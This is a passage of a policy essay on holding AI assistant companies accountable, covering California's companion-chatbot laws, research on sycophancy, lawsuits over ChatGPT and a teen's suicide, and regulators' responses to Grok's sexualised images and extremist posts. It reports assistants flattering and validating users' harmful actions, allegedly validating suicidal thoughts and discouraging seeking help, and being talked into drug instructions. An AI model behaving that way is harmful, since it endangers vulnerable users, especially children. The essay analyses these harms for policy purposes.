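The comparison has limits. Medical and legal discipline depends heavily on complaints, and critics often accuse both professions of protecting their own members. Hundreds of people also contribute to the model behind an assistant's reply, so it would make little sense to discipline an engineer over one sentence. Licensing might suit the few people who approve releases, since they know what the tests showed and can block them. California has taken only a small step towards this. Auditors under SB 1119 must assess whether the company has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them real power. An officer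 of the company must also confirm that the audit summary sent to the Attorney General is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.

### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Companies must have a protocol for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law has no rule on flattery, and legislators removed an earlier requirement for third-party audits, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025).

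In the same year, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could amount to a total ban. His concern was reasonable because a chatbot's text is generated partly at random, so almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of a terrible reply once in a million conversations.

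SB 1119, or Adam's Law, followed in 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

In June the bill still required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) sets out the bill's two-step definition. A reply was sycophantic if it validated "a user's preferences or desires" for "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and excessively so if it was likely to have "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The drafters took the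 second step from California's privacy law, which uses almost the same words to describe dark patterns, such as a website that hides the button for refusing to share data.

That definition is not in the law. Legislators struck it out and replaced it with five more concrete prohibitions, as shown in the successive versions of the bill reproduced by CalMatters (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) dates the amendment to 17 August. The new text required companies to prevent a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship with or understanding of the child, encouraging continued reliance on it for emotional support, expressing emotional attachment, or using excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". On 28 August legislators dropped the prohibition on emotional attachment and kept the other four with small changes.

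### What the final law requires

The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California and allows children to use it. A company can avoid most of the duties by keeping children out, as Character.AI said it would after several lawsuits, but it must then determine users' ages as the law prescribes. A company that does not determine ages must give every user the protections meant for children.

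Besides flattery and simulated intimacy, the company must try to prevent its chatbot from doing the following with a child:

- encouraging self-harm, drinking, drug use, disordered eating, or physical or severe emotional harm to others;
- trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a regulated medical device;
- producing obscene material or sexual abuse material;
- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or from sharing health or safety concerns with a suitable adult;
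- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, or carrying advertising that breaks the law's limits;
- encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide how much they use it.

A company is in breach if it did not take "reasonable measures" to prevent these things. One flattering reply is therefore not a violation in itself. An August draft had counted every prohibited output as a separate violation. A company that trained its model against flattery, tested it and fixed what it found would have a good defence even if some flattery got through. This avoids the trouble with AB 1064, but a prosecutor needs evidence about the company's work as well as a bad transcript.

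The risk assessment before each release covers four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must then take steps that reasonably reduce any risk it finds. It must list any child-safety experts it consulted when developing new tests, though it does not have to consult any.

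A child can sue for damages if they suffer actual harm because of a prohibited output or because the company lacked the required crisis protocol or default settings. A parent can sue on the child's behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

The legislature wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, the law on AI auditors, passed. It did, so the shorter version should apply. The official summary of SB 1119 includes the lead auditor's certification under penalty of perjury, but only the longer version contains it.

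Either way, the auditor reports on whether the company has "established and adhered to policies and practices" for complying with the law. An earlier draft asked whether the company had substantially complied. Under the final wording, the auditor can answer largely from documents. She must describe how the company tested its safeguards, but she does not have to test for flattery herself.

Parents will see little of the audit. The company writes a summary for the Attorney General within 30 business days of receiving the audit, and posts a high-level summary online within 90 days. If the Attorney General has cause to ask for the full report, the company can redact trade secrets and private information, and the report stays confidential except for use in enforcement. A 17 August draft would have sent the full report to the Attorney General, put a redacted copy online and let approved researchers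 see some of the findings.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, limits on outputs, default settings and crisis protocols become compulsory |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General to open a public complaints system, and for companies to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits; chatbots launched later need one before release |
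| 1 January 2032 | Companies with revenue under $500 million lose their exemption from audits |

The timetable seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion to take effect. Most California laws come into force on the following 1 January. If this one does, those duties will lapse six months before their replacements begin.

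### Whether anyone can measure excessive flattery

The most relevant research is by Cheng and colleagues, who published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 leading models thousands of descriptions of things people had done and compared the answers with human ones. On average the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, so if people had endorsed 40 actions out of 100, the models would have endorsed about 60. Some of the descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where the consensus was yes, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In another set, about harmful or illegal conduct, they endorsed 47% of the actions.

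The researchers then ran three experiments in which about 2,400 people read or received either sycophantic or less agreeable replies about a personal conflict. In one, participants talked to an assistant about a real quarrel of their own. A single sycophantic exchange hardened people's positions and made them less willing to take responsibility. The evidence is strong on the direction of the effect but weaker on how much damage follows, because the experiments mainly measured stated intentions. It is also weaker on children, because the participants were adults.

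An auditor could have used parts of this design to apply the June definition. People can judge fairly reliably whether a reply validates what the user wants. The effect on engagement can be measured only for a whole version of an assistant, by giving two versions to random groups of users and seeing which group comes back more, so no one can say whether a single reply "optimised engagement".

Legislators were wise to drop the definition. Impaired autonomy is the hardest part of it to apply. If the auditor measured autonomy by users' willingness to apologise after a quarrel, she would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. Since the law protects children, she would have to expose hundreds of them to replies she suspected were harmful. Even then, a company could argue that a user who became more confident had exercised his autonomy, and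 may have been right about the quarrel.

Auditors could still disagree about the final wording. For example, a 15-year-old might share her first short story, which is competent but ordinary, and ask whether it is any good. Suppose the assistant replies, "This is extraordinary. Most published writers would envy your gift." One auditor might compare the praise with the story and call it disproportionate. Another might think that the context includes a nervous beginner, and that a kind teacher might have exaggerated too. Both readings are defensible because the law does not define "context".

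In another hypothetical case, a boy of the same age has posted a friend's private messages for the whole class to read because she lied to him. The assistant replies, "That makes sense. She broke your trust, and people deserved to know what she's like." The reply contains no compliment, so an auditor who reads the law literally would not count it as praise or flattery. A colleague might answer that telling someone he behaved well when he behaved badly is the most harmful kind of flattery. The separate prohibition on encouraging severe emotional harm to others may not apply, because the boy has already posted the messages.

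The boy's case matters more, because the reply he received resembles the ones that Cheng and colleagues studied. They measured whether assistants endorsed what people had done, and an assistant can endorse an action without praising it. The June definition was unworkable, but it covered validation. Legislators then adopted a clearer test that leaves out some of the behaviour with the best evidence of harm.

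Agreement between auditors can be measured, but the percentage of matching judgments is misleading because some matches occur by chance. If two auditors read the same 100 replies and each flag 10 as excessive, but only three of those are the same, they agree on 86 replies. Two auditors who each flagged 10 at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a company would have good reason to contest a finding that rested on these two auditors.

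Auditors could do better with tests that depend less on taste. They could show an assistant the same stories twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and ask for marks out of ten. If the marks averaged 8.5 for users and 6.5 for strangers, the stories could not explain the difference. Auditors could also describe the same quarrel from each side in separate conversations. An assistant that tells both people they were entirely right has flattered at least one of them. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference is excessive, but any dispute would be about a number that both parties could check.

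### Industry's objections and the authors' answers

The legislators behind SB 1119 responded to industry's objections mostly by amending the bill. In April a coalition of trade associations set out those objections in the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). The coalition wanted the privacy and discrimination harms tied to existing law, and the legislators agreed. It also said emotional harm to "a reasonable child" was extremely difficult to interpret, because the term covers everyone from small children to 17-year-olds, with very different needs and support at home. The legislators kept that phrase. Courts are used to asking what a reasonable person would do, but a company testing a chatbot before launch can't consult a hypothetical child, and it will probably need separate tests for different ages.

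The coalition later objected that the word "sycophantic" was pejorative and its definition subjective, and asked for a list of specific, identifiable conduct instead. The August amendments gave it much of what it wanted. It also argued that the prohibition on diagnosing or treating a child could cover general wellness suggestions, but had less success there. The final law has an exception for age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances, but none for general wellness suggestions, such as telling a tired teenager to get more sleep.

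The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that auditors need clear standards, and that even researchers who have spent their careers on children and technology have not reached firm conclusions about its effects. That is a serious objection to an audit of whether a chatbot harms children. Legislators met it by settling on an easier audit, mainly of a company's policies and controls, against which the objection has much less force.

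The coalition also called the penalties excessive, because prosecutors could have sought punitive damages without showing harm, and each missed notice would have counted as a separate violation. The authors removed both features, but the remaining penalties are still substantial. If a company negligently released an update that made its assistant flatter users, and 100,000 children in California were affected, the maximum penalty for that one violation would be $500 million.

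TechNet, the trade group, complained that companies would have to follow SB 243 and SB 1119 at once, with different rules for reminders and for sexual content. Deleting SB 243's duties towards minors removed much of that overlap. TechNet also thought the time limits made no sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The three authors conceded very little on this point, and one of them, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, said they had "held the line on the essential safeguards". Parents can change the limits, but only through an account linked to the child's. Without a linked account, a 17-year-old will lose access after two hours a day, even if he has used the assistant only for schoolwork.

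## Who must answer when an assistant does harm

Even a clear rule achieves little if nobody can make the company answer for breaking it. Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, regulator or parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

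By this definition, a company can be very open without being accountable. OpenAI published two long explanations of the flattering GPT-4o update, but no reader could make it hand over the testers' messages or penalise it for the launch. An auditor can ask questions and pass judgment but usually cannot impose consequences. New York City, by contrast, could fine employers under its hiring-software law but seldom questioned them.

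### Developer, operator and user

Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework assistant on a model it rents from a large developer. The company writes the system prompt and chooses the filters. A student then talks the assistant into explaining how to make a dangerous drug. The tutoring company can say it had no part in training the model. The developer can say the tutoring company switched off a filter, and both can say the student broke the terms of use. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

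In early January 2026, when people were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, X, the social network that hosts Grok, blamed the users. Its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Those users were to blame, but the police would have had to find them one at a time, while xAI, Grok's developer, could have blocked such requests for everyone by changing its software. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which in this case was xAI.

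Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm and blame one another. OpenAI would find it harder to blame others for harm caused by ChatGPT, because it both develops the model and operates the product.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025, four months after the death of their son Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

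The Raines' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* makes seven claims. The parents accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT defectively and of failing to warn of its dangers, and they plead each accusation both as negligence and under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. The other three claims are for wrongful death, for harms Adam could have sued over himself, and for violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to order changes to a company's practices. The parents ask for age verification, parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

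OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the conversations continued. Both accounts could be accurate, because an assistant can repeatedly direct someone to help and still do harm in the rest of the conversation.

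In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Raine is among them. Coordination lets one judge settle shared questions once, but each family must still prove what happened to its own relative. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the number had grown to 33 by 1 December. No jury has yet reached a verdict in Raine.

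ChatGPT changed much sooner than that. OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. The suit, the publicity and letters from attorneys general all came within a few weeks, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

Courts can move fast when someone is in immediate danger. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Within days, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order did not require OpenAI to change ChatGPT for anyone else.

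### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

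The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. As evidence of deception, they point to OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They treat sycophancy as a way of manipulating users and making them dependent. Most also object to how OpenAI collects children's data, and Iowa has added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

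In a deception case, a state has to show that OpenAI's claims were deceptive, but it does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a case like Raine. Unlike a bereaved family, an attorney general can also usually demand documents before suing.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The suits are less than two months old and have not yet forced any change to ChatGPT. They may take years. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users, and Meta did not settle until August 2026. Nine courts could rule differently on nearly identical claims, although OpenAI might then find it simplest to apply the strictest ruling everywhere.

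### Grok and the regulators

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in replies to users. xAI deleted posts and, four days later, apologised. It said a change to Grok's instructions, live for about 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. It removed the code responsible. Poland said it would report the company to the European Commission. Neither British nor EU authorities have announced a penalty for those posts.

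The sexualised images drew a much stronger response. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made from a sample. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later.

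Two days after that, xAI limited image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Ofcom was not the only source of pressure, because Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok. The fix was also incomplete. Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when they told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

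Ofcom then spent months gathering evidence. It demanded records from X and announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography that X was supposed to block. X fixed this immediately, and in October Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding. It is still examining whether X protected people from illegal content. If it decides that X did not, it must publish a provisional view and let X respond before imposing a fine.

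The British investigation has a gap because the Online Safety Act covers only services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom can therefore investigate an image that Grok posts on X, but it said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Whether the Act protects a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her may depend on which version of Grok he used. The colleague can be prosecuted either way, because since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create or request such an image. Britain's data-protection regulator can also investigate the app. On 3 February it opened investigations into X and xAI over their use of personal data (ICO, 2026).

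The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report beforehand, as the law requires for a change this important (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". That looks like strong evidence of a breach, but the Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December.

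The Commission's earlier case against X suggests this could take years. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, after a two-year investigation, partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department moved to support X's challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

Regulators have been quicker to punish breaches of simple duties. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced the checks. Ofcom could see whether the site had them, but to judge X it has to decide whether a large company took sufficient preventive measures.

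EU legislators have since made the duty on image generators more specific. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned companies from selling AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, or selling them without reasonable safety measures to prevent this, as set out in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban covers the system's maker, so a company could no longer avoid the duty by keeping its image generator off a social network. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the existing one. She has a point about speed, but the new ban applies without the Commission having to show that Grok belongs to X's service or is a related system, as it must under the Digital Services Act.

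### Is an assistant a product?

Strict liability applies to products, such as cars and medicines, but generally not to services, such as a lawyer's advice. ChatGPT resembles a product because OpenAI supplies the same software to millions of people, but it also resembles a service because each user gets different answers.

The answer affects what the Raines must prove. Under one of California's tests for defective design, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI would then have to justify making ChatGPT so agreeable. If a judge decides ChatGPT is a service, the Raines still have their negligence claims, but would have to show that OpenAI was careless.

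Lawyers for injured users usually challenge an assistant's design rather than individual sentences it wrote. They object to the memory that kept a conversation going for months, the training that rewarded agreement, and the lack of any automatic stop. This argument succeeded at an early stage in a similar case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, when a judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed. The San Francisco court has yet to decide at trial whether it succeeds for ChatGPT.

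A new EU product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover anyone GPT-4o harmed in 2025.

### Proving that the assistant caused the harm

Courts have traditionally seen suicide as the person's own decision, so they have been reluctant to blame anyone else for it. OpenAI's defence in Raine fits this tradition. The family can answer that a company must expect some of its users to be vulnerable, and that a user's earlier illness does not excuse the company for making it worse.

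A company could harm thousands of people without any of them being able to prove it from statistics alone. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 users would go to hospital with delusions each year anyway, and that an update that makes an assistant more flattering raises the number to 30. The update causes a third of the cases, so without further evidence the chance that it caused any particular one is only one in three. A civil claimant normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. In general, if the product multiplies the risk by *R*, the chance that it caused a particular case is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which exceeds one half only when *R* is more than two. A US appeals court applied this reasoning in 1995 to claims about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness.

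Chat logs can change the odds for an individual. If a man had no history of delusions and the logs show that ChatGPT introduced the idea that his neighbours were spying on him, a jury has far more evidence than an average. Whoever controls the logs has a large advantage, which is why Judge Kahn's order to hand them over in the stalking case mattered.

Causation is even harder to prove when a user hurts somebody else. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court accepts a duty to warn, OpenAI will have to read users' conversations more closely, which will reduce their privacy.

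### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, she can sue him but not Meta. The protection does not cover anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

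That wording is a serious problem for AI companies, because the model composes the answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that generated content would not be protected, and the law's two main sponsors in Congress, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have taken the same view. Companies can argue that a model rearranges other people's writing and responds to the user's request. This argument is most plausible when an assistant quotes a web page word for word, and least plausible when it tells a teenager, in its own words, that his parents do not understand him.

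OpenAI raised Section 230 in its answer to the Raines, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law covers generated text. Section 230 is less of a risk to the eight states' case, since their main complaint is about OpenAI's own public statements. X has a stronger claim to protection when a user reposts a fake image than when Grok makes one.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

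Nearly all of the American cases against OpenAI rely on state law, so Congress could end many of them by overriding that law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to override many of those laws, though not the ones on child safety.

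An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a general override. The effect of any future override would depend heavily on its wording. A law that displaced only AI-specific rules might cancel Illinois's audits but leave the suits by the Raines and the eight states alone, because those suits rest on older laws about products, negligence and deception. A broader law could stop the suits too. Companies fairly complain about having to follow many different state rules, but a federal law that removed those rules without replacing them would leave injured users with fewer ways to seek redress. Most of the attorneys general who sued in October belong to the president's party, which suggests that a broad override would meet resistance from both parties.

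### When a fine is large enough

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that it will be caught and made to pay, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual turnover can earn an extra $50 million by releasing an update without the required safety work, and thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed $250 million to deter it. The table applies the maximum penalties in several laws, assuming the update affects 100,000 children in California and breaks each law once.

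| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected cost at 20% | Is it more than $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315, later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | No |
| California SB 1119, negligent ($5,000 per child) | $500 million | $100 million | Yes |
| California SB 1119, intentional ($15,000 per child) | $1.5 billion | $300 million | Yes |
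| EU Digital Services Act (6% of turnover) | $600 million | $120 million | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act (10% of turnover) | $1 billion | $200 million | Yes |

The Illinois caps would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught. The state's audit law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a first fine cannot exceed 0.2% of a developer's revenue. The caps may still be enough to make a company publish a document on time, since that costs little, but they are far too small to make it delay a profitable model.

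California's penalty grows with the number of children affected, which suits a product that can reach millions overnight. If the update affected only 2,000 children, though, the maximum for negligence would be $10 million and the expected cost $2 million. European fines are based on turnover rather than the number of victims, so a small company that does great harm would face a low maximum. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the factors that determine the size of a fine, including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company had done it before.

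Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% deters as much as doubling the fine, without threatening careful companies with ruin over an honest mistake. This is a good reason to spend money on auditors, access to logs and protection for whistleblowers. Delay weakens deterrence, because a company may discount a fine it expects to pay in four years.

Becker's calculation leaves out reputation, private damages and the time managers spend on a scandal. xAI restricted Grok before any regulator had fined the company. The calculation also assumes that a company knows it is breaking a rule. OpenAI did not think it was releasing an unusually flattering model in April 2025, so the threat of a fine could have helped only by making it check the model more carefully before release.

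### Complaints, incident reports and recalls

Lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to correct one bad answer, and a complaints body could be quicker. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms without charging the customer, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. A similar body for assistants could order a company to correct a false statement about someone or reopen a wrongly closed account. American law already gives a narrower remedy to people whose intimate images are shared without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The complaints system that SB 1119 requires in California does not rule on individual disputes.

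A complaints body would miss most sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery seldom complain about it. Incident reporting would instead require the company to report harm. American drug makers must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, whether or not they believe the drug was responsible. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have to report every death or hospital admission it learned of that followed heavy use of ChatGPT. A regulator might then notice a cluster of cases after a particular update long before 33 families had found lawyers. Illinois already requires companies to report serious safety incidents, but its law is too narrow for this purpose because it deals with catastrophes.

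A count of suicides in the reports would not show whether ChatGPT had contributed to any of them. Among 500 million users, tens of thousands would die by suicide each year at the global average rate, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The regulator would need data from the company to compare versions of the assistant, or to compare heavy users with similar people who used it less.

Recall is the strongest remedy, and the attorneys general asked for it in their letter of December 2025. Recalling an assistant is much easier than recalling a car because users don't have to return anything, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. The difficulty is commercial pressure. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. A regulator would be better placed to resist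 that pressure, though it would also have to consider people who relied on the old version for work. An injunction under SB 1119 could have much the same effect as a recall for children in California, but no court can recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

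## What "the public interest" could mean for an assistant's answers

Before regulators and courts can hold a company to a standard for its assistant's answers, somebody has to decide what that standard should be. Most people would agree that it should serve the public interest. Some of them mean that an assistant should behave as most people want, and others that it should leave people better off. Still others want it to respect people's rights and keep democratic debate healthy, or would accept whatever a fair procedure decides. These interpretations lead to different answers when, for example, a mother asks for the best case against vaccinating her son.

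### One request, four answers

Suppose she is asking about the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. There is an honest but weak case against it. The vaccine causes a fever-related seizure in roughly one child in 3,000 to 4,000, usually without lasting harm. A boy in a town where nearly everyone else has had the vaccine is unlikely to catch measles even if he isn't vaccinated. Some parents also object on principle to schools making vaccination compulsory. The best-known argument, that the vaccine causes autism, is false. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found no increase in autism among vaccinated children. Measles kills one to three of every 1,000 children who catch it, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

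If the standard is what most people want, the best evidence comes from *CoVal*, an OpenAI study (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries wrote and rated criteria for answers to contested questions. One question, like the mother's, asked for one side of an argument, in this case the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The top criteria included giving factual, sourced advantages in a neutral tone, but also mentioning how polygyny affects gender equality. Most people would probably want the mother to get the real arguments and the main facts against them too. But a majority can also want something harmful, as when users in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o.

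On the welfare reading, the assistant should give whichever answer has the best results, above all for the boy. It might ask whether he has a severe immune deficiency, which is a sound medical reason to avoid this vaccine, and then explain why the rest of the case is weak. But it is hard to predict what the mother will do. A refusal might send her to a website that gives her false information. In a 2014 trial by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, debunking the autism claim reduced belief in it but made the most sceptical parents less willing to vaccinate. Later studies of corrections have rarely found such a backlash.

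What serves welfare also depends on whose welfare counts. About 95% of people need to be immune to stop measles from spreading. One unvaccinated boy in a well-vaccinated town runs little extra risk, but if every parent reasoned this way, the protection would disappear. A family doctor who bends the advice for one anxious mother does little harm to anyone else, but an assistant may give the same advice to a million mothers.

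On the rights reading, the mother is an adult entitled to hear the strongest version of an argument. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive "information and ideas of all kinds". She may want to test her own opinion, or to speak against a vaccine mandate at a public meeting. OpenAI leaned this way in February 2025, when *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore and debate controversial subjects without arbitrary restrictions. But the boy has rights too, including a right to health under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, so somebody still has to weigh his rights against hers.

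Digital rights organisations often leave that weighing to others. Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* asks companies to commission independent audits of how their models affect free expression, privacy and discrimination, and to publish how often their services refuse requests. A reader could learn from the refusal figures how often an assistant turns such mothers away, but not whether it is right to do so.

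A fair procedure would have to run before anyone knew the answer. For example, a hundred randomly chosen people might hear from doctors and from parents who refuse vaccines, then vote on a rule. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collective Constitutional AI* that people may accept principles they disagree with if the process that produced them was fair. But a fair vote can still produce a bad rule. The voters would also need some idea of the public interest to guide them, so the procedure mainly determines who chooses among the other interpretations of the term.

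An assistant could tell the mother about the vaccine's real side effects under any of these readings. The readings differ more if she then asks for a leaflet to give other parents that contains only the arguments against the vaccine. A welfare standard would probably forbid the leaflet because it puts other people's children at risk. A rights standard would probably allow it if every claim in it was true, since she could lawfully write it herself. Most people might want the assistant to add a warning, though she could delete it.

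### What broadcasters had to do

Governments have had to define the public interest before, most directly in broadcasting. Under the Communications Act of 1934, an American radio or television station needs a licence, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may grant only if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In a 1949 report, the FCC said this standard required stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on important and controversial public issues and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. These two duties became known as the Fairness Doctrine.

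The doctrine reached the Supreme Court because of a radio programme. In November 1964 the station WGCB in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, the author of a critical book about the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook demanded free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC sided with Cook. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) the Court upheld the FCC's decision without dissent. It reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could require those who got one to share it with others. It called the rights of viewers and listeners "paramount". The justices added that they could reconsider if the doctrine reduced coverage of public issues.

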